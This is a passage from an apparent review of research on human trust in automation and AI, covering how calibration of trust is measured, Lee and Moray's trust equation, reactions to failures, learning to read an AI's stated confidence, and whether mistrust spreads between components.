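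All fifteen sessions began in undertrust, before anyone had used the chatbot. The starting figure for trustworthiness was 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge exam. The starting figure for trust came from answers on a 7-point scale, which Ding and colleagues converted by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, so a 5 became 0.67. The average starting trust was 0.658, so the software classified people who were quite favourable to the chatbot as trusting it too little. They recognise that their choice of figures produced this result.

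They also found that the cause of the gap can't be identified from the gap alone. If it widens, the user may have become more trusting, the chatbot may have become worse, or one of the estimates may be poor. They recommend recording the evidence behind each figure and judging calibration from that record. The same advice applies to the driving aid, since an error of +17 points is more informative once we know that it comes from rain and lane keeping.

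One way around the lack of a common scale for trust and capability is to measure the correlation between them, which stays the same if we stretch or shift the trust scale. The correlation can show whether a person places more trust in the functions that work better. But it can't detect someone who trusts everything 20 points too much, so it measures part of resolution but not calibration.

A better approach is to ask people for a percentage, such as how often an aid will keep its lane in rain, because the answer is in the same units as the aid's performance. This measures a belief, however, while Lee and See define trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs. The drawback may be minor for lay users. In the study of skin lesions, people's ratings of trust correlated at 0.87 with their estimates of accuracy and at 0.93 with their ratings of trustworthiness. Perhaps people do not distinguish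 these things, or perhaps they gave the same answer because they saw three similar sliders under each picture. Either way, this study gives little reason to think that the accuracy estimates missed much that the trust ratings captured.

### Ratings for each function

Researchers can fill in the table directly by asking about each function in each condition. Asking the driver about lane keeping in clear weather and again in rain would reveal the errors of -11 and +17 and show whether the driver distinguishes between the two conditions. Jieun Lee's operators answered questions of this kind when they rated the pump rather than the whole plant, though they rated only one function.

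The number of questions grows quickly, however, and repeating them every few minutes would interrupt the work being studied. Asking may also change the answer. A driver who has never thought about rain will think about it when asked, and may invent a distinction that would never have affected their driving. The researcher also chooses the categories, and if the aid's performance depends on worn road markings, separate ratings for rain and clear weather will miss most of the error.

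Measuring temporal specificity requires trust ratings from more than one moment. But *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covered 65 papers and found that about a third of the user studies measured trust only once.

Even with repeated ratings, the measurements of trust and trustworthiness have to refer to the same moment. Ding and colleagues had an observer lower the estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness before a flawed answer reached the user, but updated the user's trust only after the user rated it. In one session, the estimate fell from 0.730 to 0.492 while the user's trust stayed at 0.876, so the log recorded serious overtrust before the user could have noticed anything wrong. At the next step, the user's trust fell to 0.650.

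### Estimates of accuracy, trial by trial

Some experimenters ask for a new estimate after every answer the system gives. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks of ten trials each. The assistant was right 30% of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. On every trial, people chose whether to let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

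This design gives a figure for every function and moment, in the same units as capability. This resolves the objection about scales and shows functional and temporal specificity. A person who estimates 60 for all three tasks is right on average, but 30 points too high on grammar and 30 points too low on pictures.

A person can reason correctly and still get one of these estimates wrong. The assistant's errors fell at random within each task, so some people will have seen two correct answers at the start of the grammar task. An estimate of 60 at that point is twice the true figure, but the person has some evidence for it.

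People at work rarely learn the right answer within seconds, so trial-by-trial estimates with full feedback show how people judge a system under unusually good conditions. Ventura and colleagues did not tell participants which predictions about skin lesions were correct, and this may be why calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) uses two scores to assess people's confidence in individual answers from language models. Calibration error is the gap between how confident people are and how often the answers are right. The other score, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means people distinguished right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means they did no better than guessing.

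If a model answers 75% of questions correctly, a person who is 75% confident in every answer has no calibration error and an AUC of 0.5. The driver who trusts everything at 87% is the same kind of case. Statisticians would call both perfectly calibrated, because events to which they give a certain probability happen that often. But the driver's trust doesn't match the system's capability in any cell. Readers who see users described as "well calibrated" therefore need to know which comparison the researchers made.

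The difference also matters for machines that report their own confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an average AUC of 0.79 for one method of scoring a language model's confidence, across 30 combinations of model and task. In one of its examples, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers. A user who followed such scores could know the model's average accuracy and still have trouble picking out its errors.

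### Inferring trust from reliance

Researchers can also observe what people do instead of asking them questions. About 26% of the papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed used only behaviour to judge whether trust was appropriate, about 40% used self-reports, and about 20% used both. The rest had no user study that measured it. Observing behaviour requires no extra effort from the user, and researchers can record it for each function at each moment. It also shows whether a distinction that someone makes on a questionnaire affects what they do.

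One way to measure calibration is to compare how much people rely on a system with how much they ideally would. Jensen and colleagues had people search images for dangerous vehicles. People could check an image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. Because the researchers knew the aid's reliability, they could calculate the best number of images to hand over. In one condition, they could count handing over 18 as overtrust and handing over 10 as undertrust. But as Wischnewski and colleagues point out, someone might hand over 18 images just to have less work.

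The most common behavioural measure is how often people agree with the system when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. For a question with two possible answers, this equals how often their final answers are correct, so an expert who answered every question correctly would get a perfect score without ever looking at the system's output. To avoid this, some researchers ask for an answer before showing the system's advice, then count how often people switch to the system's answer. Switching is better evidence that the advice influenced people, but counting switches misses cases where the advice made someone more certain of their first answer.

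Software companies use a similar measure, the share of an AI assistant's code that programmers accept. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises studies that treat a high acceptance rate as trust, including some with co-authors from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Many programmers say they distrust the accuracy of these assistants but use them anyway, perhaps because they are short of time or find correcting a poor draft quicker than writing from scratch.

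### Does calibrated trust add anything to appropriate reliance?

If researchers infer trust from reliance, "calibrated trust" may be only another name for appropriate reliance, which means relying on a system when one should. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, write that the two ideas are conceptually distinct but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. A typical study changes how trustworthy a system is and records how much people rely on it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), for example, lists agreement with the AI and the accuracy of people's final answers among the usual measures of trust. Benk and Sokol do not conclude that trust is irrelevant. But if no study could distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance, the field could drop the term "calibrated trust" without loss.

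The objection succeeds against studies that record only reliance. Calling their results findings about trust adds a claim about the user's attitude that the researchers never checked.

Some defenders of the distinction between trust and reliance appeal to feelings. Wischnewski and colleagues note that people feel betrayed when trust fails, but not when mere reliance fails. This test is little help with machines such as pumps and autopilots, and Lee and See's definition of trust does not include betrayal.

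Trust and reliance differ when researchers measure them separately. Biswas and colleagues asked people to estimate the assistant's accuracy and to rate their confidence in doing the task alone, before they chose who would answer. Both measures predicted the choice. By a rough conversion of the published figures, an estimate 10 points higher went with about 21% higher odds of letting the assistant answer, at the same level of self-confidence. Self-confidence 10 points higher went with about 14% lower odds, at the same estimate of the assistant. So two people could have the same correct opinion of the assistant and rely on it differently. These figures do not prove causation, because the experimenters did not assign people their beliefs or their self-confidence. But the figures would be hard to explain if trust and reliance were the same thing.

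The distinction also affects how to correct inappropriate reliance. Suppose two people refuse to let the assistant answer questions about pictures, which it answers correctly 90% of the time. One thinks it is right half the time. The other knows the true figure but wrongly believes that he or she never makes a mistake. Their reliance is identical and equally inappropriate. Showing them the assistant's record would help the first person but give the second no new information. A researcher who had logged only their choices could not tell which person the record would help.

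Benk and Sokol raise a different difficulty for both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. They argue that calibration needs a fixed question with a knowable right answer, and that many decisions people now bring to AI have neither. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in a foggy trail with a storm coming. An app recommends the left path because it is shorter, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker's trust in the app's distances was well calibrated, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about.

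In the notation above, C(f, c, t) has a value only if someone can say what counts as performing function f correctly. That is possible for holding a lane, keeping a pump at its target or finding the shorter path. It may not be possible for "help me decide what to do in this storm", in which case C has no value for the hiker's trust to match. Naming the function precisely at least shows the hiker what the app's good record covers, though the hiker still has to decide whether to take the shorter path.

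## How people form trust and revise it after failures

A system's record covers only the conditions it has already met, so people need other kinds of information to judge how it will do in new ones. Lee and See divide the information behind trust into three kinds:

- Performance is what the system does, including how reliable and predictable it has been.
- Process is how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
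- Purpose is what its designers built it for, and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

If a lane-keeping aid has worked well for a year in a warm, dry city, that record is good evidence about dry city streets but poor evidence about snow. A driver who knows that the aid finds the lane by detecting painted lines can predict that it will fail when snow covers them, even without having seen it fail. A driver who reads in the manual that the designers built the aid for motorways has some reason to trust it on an unfamiliar motorway and to be wary on a farm track, although this shows only what the designers intended, not whether they succeeded.

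On the Royal Majesty, knowing how the system worked would have been more useful to the officers than years of seeing it perform well. Their experience of "chopping" could not have taught them that the alarm would stay silent when the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, but an officer who knew that the receiver could switch, and which two positions the alarm compared, could have worked it out.

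People also infer one kind of information from another. An operator can form an idea of how a pump works by watching it for long enough, or estimate how well it will perform from knowing how it works. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when these inferences conflict, for example when a manual describes a pump as self-correcting but the operator sees it drift for an hour. They also expect trust to be more stable when it rests on several kinds of information rather than one, though their evidence for this comes from relationships between people.

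Information about how a system works can also mislead people. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) describes an online game in which people had 20 seconds to count the odd circles on a hidden grid, with the help of an automated searcher. Some searchers swept the grid row by row, some wandered at random, and others went straight to each odd circle, which looked much like wandering. Whatever its path, a searcher reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the odd circles it had found. People gave higher trust ratings to searchers that reported more, but also to those whose paths were easier to follow. A tidy path helps a partner decide where else to look, but it is not evidence that the searcher will report everything it finds.

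### Reasoning, analogy and feeling

Lee and See describe three processes by which people form trust from information. In the analytic process, a person reasons from evidence. An operator might count how often a pump has kept to its target, consider the consequences of a failure, and decide how far to trust it. In the analogical process, a person judges by category, rule or reputation, as when an operator trusts a new pump because the same company made the old one. In the affective process, a person responds with feeling, such as unease at an unfamiliar noise.

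Reputation can offset the effect of direct experience. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after some false alarms, but Lee and See cite an experiment in which gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. Trust that depends on a category or a rule can collapse in abnormal situations, when the usual assurances no longer apply.

Feelings sometimes reflect information that a person would struggle to put into words. One operator told Zuboff that he used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and that he felt uncomfortable away from that sound and sight. His discomfort was reasonable, because he now had only a screen in place of the signs he knew how to read.

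Lee and See think that feelings influence reasoning about trust more than reasoning influences feelings. Part of their evidence comes from a gambling task in which healthy players showed a bodily stress response before risky choices and began to avoid those choices before they could explain why. Patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes showed no such response to large losses and played badly. These results are good evidence that feelings can guide choices under risk, but they don't establish that feelings outweigh reasoning when an operator decides whether to trust an automated pump.

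Judgements by category and reputation develop over years of work with colleagues and procedures, so a few laboratory sessions can capture little of them. Lee and See therefore advise care in applying laboratory results to real workplaces. Their caution matters because most studies of trust in automation use microworlds. Moray and Inagaki reviewed the laboratory research in 1999 in *Laboratory studies of trust between humans and machines in automated systems*.

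### Does faith come first or last?

Muir expected trust in a machine to grow as trust between romantic partners does. According to the psychologist John Rempel and his colleagues, partners first learn to predict each other's behaviour, then come to see each other as dependable, and finally have faith, a general confidence that the other will not let them down. Zuboff saw a similar progression among workers using new technology, from trial and error to understanding and then to faith.

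Muir and Moray found the opposite order in their pasteurisation experiments. Faith was important early on, followed by dependability and then predictability. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they saw it do anything, so at first they could only trust its purpose. Evidence about its performance came later. On this view, performance, process and purpose are different sources of trust, and people draw on whichever is available.

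Jieun Lee's replications support neither order. In two experiments with the milk plant and one with partly automated driving, dependability was generally the best predictor of overall trust throughout. Lee and See's explanation fits this result, but it would fit almost any order, because some information is always available. Researchers could test it properly by giving one group a description of the machine's purpose and another only a record of its performance, then checking whether the two groups' trust develops in different orders. In all these studies, researchers also inferred the basis of trust from correlations between ratings that the same person gave at the same time, but someone who likes the pump may rate it highly on everything.

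### Lee and Moray's experiment

John Lee and Neville Moray measured how trust changes from one trial to the next in an experiment published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, report 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, with pump faults at trials 26 and 40. A faulty pump did not deliver the flow it was set to. According to Dekarske and colleagues, the pump failed for a single trial on one day and for every trial on another. This let Lee and Moray compare a transient fault with a lasting one.

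After each trial, participants rated the plant from 1 to 10, following instructions to assess its predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this wording encouraged people to tie trust closely to the plant's performance.

Trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault. Lee and See report that it recovered after the transient fault, though not immediately. With the lasting fault, trust kept falling until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. Changes in the plant's output affected operators' ratings of performance more than their ratings of process or purpose, while a fault affected ratings of process most. This makes sense because output can fall for many reasons, but a pump that does not follow its setting has an internal problem.

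### The equation and what it predicts

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give it with its fitted numbers, which multiply out to:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t-1) - 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t-1) + 0.062 P(t) - 0.013 P(t-1)

T(t) is the trust rating after trial t, and T(t-1) is the rating after the previous trial. P is performance, from 0 to 100. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the plant's output divided by its input. F is the size of the fault, which Lee and Moray coded as 0 for no fault and 1 to 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. The full equation also has a random term for everything else that affects trust.

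The number 0.570 represents the inertia of trust. If something unusual raises or lowers trust by one point, 0.57 of a point remains after the next trial, 0.32 after the one after that, and so on. A person with more inertia would have less temporal specificity, because their trust would take longer to follow a change in the system's capability.

The inertia term carries 57% of the first drop in trust forward to the next trial, which is more than the ratings showed. F(t-1) has a positive sign because it offsets part of that carried-over drop, not because old faults make people more trusting.

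If performance stays at 80 and there are no faults for a long time, the equation settles at a trust rating of 9.1. The table shows the trust ratings the equation predicts if a fault of the largest size then lasts one trial or is permanent, assuming performance stays at 80.

| Trial | Trust, one-trial fault | Trust, lasting fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Fault begins | 6.2 | 6.2 |
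| One trial later | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Two trials later | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Three trials later | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| Eventually | 9.1 | 5.0 |

In practice a bad fault also reduces output. If performance drops by 20 points on the trial with the transient fault, predicted trust falls by 4.2 points instead of 3.0 and is still almost a point low on the next trial. John Lee's dissertation accordingly describes the effects of both kinds of fault as spread over several trials.

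When a fault persists, the equation predicts that trust will recover only if performance improves, as it can when operators learn to work around the fault and raise the plant's output. The equation has no term for understanding, so it predicts the same trust for an operator who has worked out what is wrong with the pump as for one who has not, provided that their output and previous trust are the same.

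### Limits of the equation

Lee and Moray's trust equation goes back only one trial. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding results from two or three trials back had not improved the fit. That finding comes from participants with little experience of a slow and harmless process. Raeth and Reising wanted to predict the trust of fighter pilots, so they extended the equation further back in time and added an allowance for danger. They also had to extend the fault codes beyond 35%, and they set code 5 at total failure. John Lee advised them that 45% would be a more likely extension of his data. Their report contains predictions for simulated missions but no trust ratings from pilots to check them against.

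Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nobody has explained why trust should be a simple weighted sum of earlier trust, performance and faults. At a steady performance of 90, the equation predicts a trust rating of 10.3 out of 10, which is one sign that trust isn't such a sum.

The equation also gives the hundredth failure as much influence as the first. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) compares it with a model in which trust stabilizes as a person gains experience with the same machine, and the newer model predicted people's ratings better. Trust might stabilize because each new failure is a smaller share of what the person has seen. After one more failure, someone who has seen a robot succeed in four cases out of five should lower their estimate of its reliability from 80% to 67%, while someone who has seen it succeed in 80 cases out of 100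 should lower theirs only to 79%.

### Do people overreact to failures?

Studies commonly find that one failure lowers trust more than one success raises it. Yang and colleagues tested this with more failures than earlier experiments had included. They showed 75 people a long series of pictures, then gave them 40 pairs and asked which picture in each pair they had seen before. People chose, received a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid. Failures changed their trust more than successes did.

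Someone who only tracked how often a mostly reliable aid was right would lower their estimate more after a failure than they raised it after a success, a pattern researchers often call a negativity bias. If the aid has been right in 80% of cases, a success is 20 points above that average and a failure is 80 points below it, so one failure moves the running average four times as much as one success. To show that people overreact to failures, an experimenter would have to find a ratio larger than the one that counting produces.

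Other results from the same experiment are harder to defend as good reasoning. When the aid was wrong, people lost more trust if their own final answer was also wrong, even though the aid had made the same mistake either way. People also gained more trust from a correct recommendation when they had got the answer wrong on their own, and lost slightly more from a wrong one when they had got it right.

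Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged automation more harshly for failing at easy tasks than at difficult ones. This may make some sense, because an aid that fails where a person would succeed gives that person less reason to use it, and its next mistake may be just as hard to foresee.

### Small unpredictable faults and large constant ones

The size of a fault is a poor predictor of how much trust people lose. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large constant error did, both in Muir and Moray's work and in a later study by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh.

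If a pump always runs 10% above its target, an operator who wants a flow of 100 can enter 91 and get almost exactly that. If a second pump varies between 5% below its target and 5% above, its average error is much smaller, but the operator can't correct for it in advance and has to keep watching. Lee and See define trust in terms of whether the machine will help a person achieve their goals. By that definition, an operator can reasonably trust the first pump more, despite its larger error. Error rate alone is therefore not a good measure of capability when the operator can compensate for the errors.

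The same reasoning explains why, as Lee and See note, people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. Knowing about the fault lets them plan for it instead of being surprised by it.

Jieun Lee's replications give weaker support. In the simulated pasteurisation plant, neither the occurrence nor the type of failure had much effect on trust. Lee concludes that people care mainly about whether a failure brings a serious risk, and less about its type. Failures in a simulation put nobody at risk, so they may not produce large effects.

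### Why trust may not return after a repair

Suppose a pump runs badly on Monday and an engineer repairs it overnight. Two operators saw the same fault, but one began the week with slightly less trust in the pump. The more trusting operator leaves it in automatic on Tuesday, sees it work, and soon trusts it again. The other switches to manual and sees nothing that would change their mind. By Friday, the small difference in their trust has become a large one.

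Lee and See describe a feedback loop in which trust affects whether people use a system, and using it gives them evidence that affects their trust. They suggest the loop could explain why individuals differ so much, and why operators often settle into fully manual or fully automatic control. It might also explain why trust in Lee and Moray's experiment did not recover completely when the automation improved. The equation cannot represent this incomplete recovery, because in it trust always returns to its old level once the faults stop and performance recovers.

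Trust is hardest to regain in automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, because an operator who has taken over by hand can no longer watch it work. Operators can keep checking automation that gathers information even when they distrust it. For example, if a system marks possible targets on a radar display, the operator can still compare the marks with the raw picture and notice if they improve.

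Operators can still gather evidence about automation they mistrust. John Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. A suspicious operator may therefore learn about a repair sooner than a trusting one, as long as the pump stays in automatic. If the operator becomes suspicious enough to switch the pump off, the evidence stops. Some operators get around this by deliberately trying a mode they doubt for a while, accepting worse performance to learn how it behaves.

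High trust can sustain itself in a similar way. People who trust a system tend to check it less often, so they can miss occasional faults and come to trust it even more.

### Is there a reliability below which trust collapses?

Several researchers have reported that trust declines gradually as a system becomes less reliable, then drops quickly once reliability falls to a certain level. Lee and See list estimates for this level of 90% from Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, who studied fault management under time pressure, 70% from a study of a navigation aid for drivers, and 60% from another experiment. They conclude that no single level of reliability leads to distrust, because the effect of failures depends on their timing, their consequences and what people had expected.

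Differences in the consequences of success and failure could alone explain why people stop trusting automation at widely different levels of reliability. Suppose a traffic service saves a driver ten minutes when it is right and delays the driver by five when it is wrong. At 60% reliability, it still saves an average of four minutes a trip. A plant controller that saves five minutes when it works but causes a 100-minute shutdown when it fails loses an average of more than five minutes a run, even at 90% reliability. An operator who stopped trusting the controller at 90% and a driver who kept trusting the traffic service at 60% could therefore both be well calibrated.

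People who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they find that it isn't, even if it is still better at the task than they are.

A 70% threshold also appears in a meta-analysis cited by Yang and colleagues, in which automation improved people's performance above that level of reliability and could worsen it below. People's trust need not change at the same point as the automation's usefulness. The threshold also would not apply to everyone. An aid that is right 70% of the time could help a person who is right 55% of the time alone, but would harm the performance of someone who is right 95% of the time alone and always follows its advice.

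### Reliability that rises or falls

Trust also depends on whether people see good or bad performance first. Lee and See cite a 1998 experiment by Jean Fox and Deborah Boehm-Davis in which people continued to trust and use a system less after it improved if its reliability had started low. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined.

In a later pair of experiments, people judged over 300 trials whether images were mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from an automated aid whose reliability changed in steps. Trust fell when the aid's reliability dropped from 100% to 50%, but it also fell among people whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. Trust rose only in a group whose aid started at 70% and improved.

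The experimenters never told people which answers were correct, and the colours were split 51 to 49, so an improvement in the aid would have been hard to notice. An early impression that it was useless could therefore last a long time. Users of a system that improves through updates may have much the same problem if they rarely find out whether its answers were right.

Lee and See call this kind of lag hysteresis, a term from physics for a response that depends on the direction of change. Knowing a system's present reliability is therefore not enough to determine how much a person trusts it. If an aid is now 75% reliable, someone who used it when it was 100% reliable may overtrust it, while someone who used it when it was 50% reliable may undertrust it.

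### Learning to read an AI's confidence

Many AI systems give a confidence level with each answer, and it is often too high. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. In each of 50 trials, the 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told the answer. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

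Li and Steyvers gave four groups of people an AI that was right half the time, but varied how its stated confidence related to its accuracy. The confidence was accurate for one group, too high for another and too low for a third. For the fourth group it was reversed, so the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence. The table shows how often people judged the AI correctly.

| AI's stated confidence | Trials 1 to 10 | Trials 41 to 50 |
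|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence that was too high or too low about as well as they learned to use accurate confidence. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn to use. In the reversed-confidence group, 44% of people were still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

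Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two quantities for each person. Baseline trust, b, is how far the person trusts the AI whatever confidence it reports. Sensitivity, w, is how much the person's judgement changes with that confidence. If the AI reports confidence c, the person's estimate v that it is right follows from:

log(v / (1 - v)) = b + w log(c / (1 - c))

After each answer, the person compares v with the outcome, counted as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both b and w in proportion to the error. The average person started with a b of 0.60 and a w of 0.69, and so would put the AI's chance of being right at 89% when it reported 90% confidence. If the AI then turned out to be wrong, the average learning rates for the group whose AI was overconfident would lower b to 0.19 and w to 0.59, and the person would give the next 90% report an 82%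 chance of being right. Most of the change is in b, the baseline trust. The person trusts the AI less in general but still treats high confidence as a better sign than low confidence.

The model separates two errors in trusting an AI that a single trust score would combine. If b is too high, a person trusts everything too much, and if w is near zero, they fail to tell good answers from bad ones, a problem of resolution. People who failed to learn the reversed signal ended with an average w of 0.01. They had stopped believing that high confidence was a good sign but had not learned that it was a bad one, so they more or less ignored it. Those who did learn the reversed signal reached an average w of -2.15.

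The task was easier than most real uses of an AI. Someone who knew exactly what the confidence reports meant could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. In over 99% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer would have had the more favourable report, compared with an average of 79% for the language model scores in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*. With a noisier signal, a confident mistake is weaker evidence that the AI is overconfident, and people would need many more answers to learn how much to discount its reports. Li and Steyvers also expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or absent.

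## Whether trust in one function spreads to another

A person who has learned how far to trust one function of a system still has to decide how far to trust the others. Suppose a car's lane-keeping aid lets the car drift over the line twice in one morning. If the driver then trusts lane keeping less but the automatic brakes as much as before, researchers call this component-specific trust. If the driver also trusts the brakes less, they call it system-wide trust.

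A simple way to measure how far mistrust spreads is to divide the loss of trust in the part that worked by the loss of trust in the part that failed. The spread is 0 for a driver who judges the parts separately and 1 for a driver who loses the same amount of trust in both. Many people probably fall in between. For example, if lane keeping fails and a driver's trust drops by 30 points in lane keeping and 10 points in the brakes, the spread is one third.

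### Pumps and heaters

In John Lee and Neville Moray's simulated juice plant, one of the three automated parts sometimes failed while the other two worked perfectly. Operators' trust in the faulty part could change while their trust in the others stayed the same, according to the literature review in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022).

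In Muir and Moray's two experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators who came to distrust one function of an automatic component also trusted another function of that component less. Their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant, or to other systems. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

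A sensible operator would behave roughly this way. Suppose a pump both moves the milk and reports its own flow rate. Damage to the pump's controller could impair both functions, so a wrong report is some reason to doubt the pumping, but no reason to doubt a heater that has its own controller and has held its temperature all week.

The results do not rule out a small spread of trust between independent components. Experiments that require so much training tend to be small (Jieun Lee's first replication of this work had twelve operators), and a modest effect is easy to miss in a small group.

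### Gauges and drones

Experiments with panels of gauges gave the opposite result. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Keller and Rice concluded that people combined their experience of both aids into one estimate of how reliable the whole system was.

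Stephen Rice and his colleagues then tried to find the limits of this effect. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes their series of experiments. In a two-gauge experiment by Keller and Rice, the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one. But one bad aid is half of a two-gauge system, so a general loss of trust is not very surprising.

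A 2010 experiment therefore used four gauges, with three perfect aids for each imperfect one. It also dropped the tracking task and used aids that missed failures instead of raising false alarms, but the effect remained. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) reports a four-gauge task with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information about the aids and feedback on their performance helped people do the task better, but their rates of agreement with each aid still showed a largely system-wide strategy. The two experiments are so similar that they may be the same one, so it is safer to count them once.

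*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports an experiment with eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The unreliable aid raised false alarms for some people and missed failures for others. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the perfect aids, and false alarms did so more. This was true both when an aid gave a warning and when it gave none. Perhaps false alarms do more damage because nobody can overlook them, while a miss may go unnoticed.

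If people trusted every aid according to the average reliability of the whole set, the number of aids would change which errors they made. The table shows what would happen if one aid were 70% reliable and the rest were perfect.

| Number of aids | Trust in every aid | Error for each perfect aid | Error for the bad aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | -15 | +15 |
| 4 | 92.5 | -7.5 | +22.5 |
| 8 | 96.25 | -3.75 | +26.25 |

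A person who averages their trust across one good aid and one bad one undertrusts the good aid as much as they overtrust the bad one. With seven good aids and one bad, their trust in the good ones is nearly right, but they badly overtrust the bad one. On a large panel, the greater danger of averaging would therefore be that people keep trusting the bad component, although researchers have mostly worried about lost trust in good ones.

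Trust sometimes spreads only partly from one component to another. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, had people supervise four simulated drones that classified targets as friendly or hostile. When one drone was inaccurate and people received information about performance, they rated the other three as less trustworthy, although those three were always correct. They also checked the drones' classifications more often, spent longer on each check and made more mistakes. But people could tell which drone was worse, and as Lopez and colleagues point out, the feedback did stop them from trusting all four equally.

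"System-wide trust" therefore covers two different findings. Keller and Rice use the term for a single judgement of the whole system, which is a spread of 1. Lopez and colleagues use it for any effect of one component on trust in another, even a spread of 0.1. This wide definition may explain some of the apparent conflict with the pasteurisation studies, because a spread of 0.1 is much closer to Muir and Moray's result than to complete averaging.

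### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

Rice and colleagues also tested whether mistrust spreads between largely unrelated machines. They asked 94 people in an online survey to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that there was no emergency. In the other, nothing went wrong. Participants rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat's video monitor on a scale from -3 to +3. Another 120 people imagined driving a hire car. In one version, the low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. These participants rated their trust in the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes.

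In both surveys, people who read about a failure gave lower ratings, and Rice and colleagues conclude that mistrust spread to devices people had no information about. However, the test they report for this averages over all five devices, so a large drop for the masks alone could have produced the result. They also found that the size of the drop depended on the device, so people were not simply giving the whole aeroplane a single rating.

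Even if trust in the landing gear did fall, there might have been good reason. An airline that lets its oxygen masks drop by accident may be careless with maintenance in general, and a passenger has no other evidence about the landing gear. The same goes for a hire car with a broken fuel light. Unlike the operators in the pasteurisation plant, who could watch the heater working, these people had only the story to go on.

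The researchers also tested whether personal characteristics predicted how much trust people lost in the devices that had not failed. Of twelve characteristics in the flight survey, including age, income, education and fear of flying, the only predictor was feeling negative when automated devices fail. People who reported this feeling lost more trust, and it accounted for 21% of the variation in the flight survey and 18% in the car survey. Asking about this feeling is close to asking about the loss of trust itself, though the result does fit Lee and See's view that feelings influence trust.

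### Why the studies disagree

People who have to fly a drone and watch gauges at the same time may not have enough attention left to track how reliable each function is separately. Lopez and colleagues note that the studies finding system-wide trust often gave people a hard task, a second task or a time limit. These conditions also leave people little choice about using the automation. Workload probably makes the problem worse, but it cannot fully explain it, because the effect persisted in the four-gauge experiment that had no second task.

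Mistrust spread in the four-gauge and drone experiments even though people had feedback. Poor feedback could also cause mistrust to spread, since people can't judge each aid separately without knowing which one was wrong.

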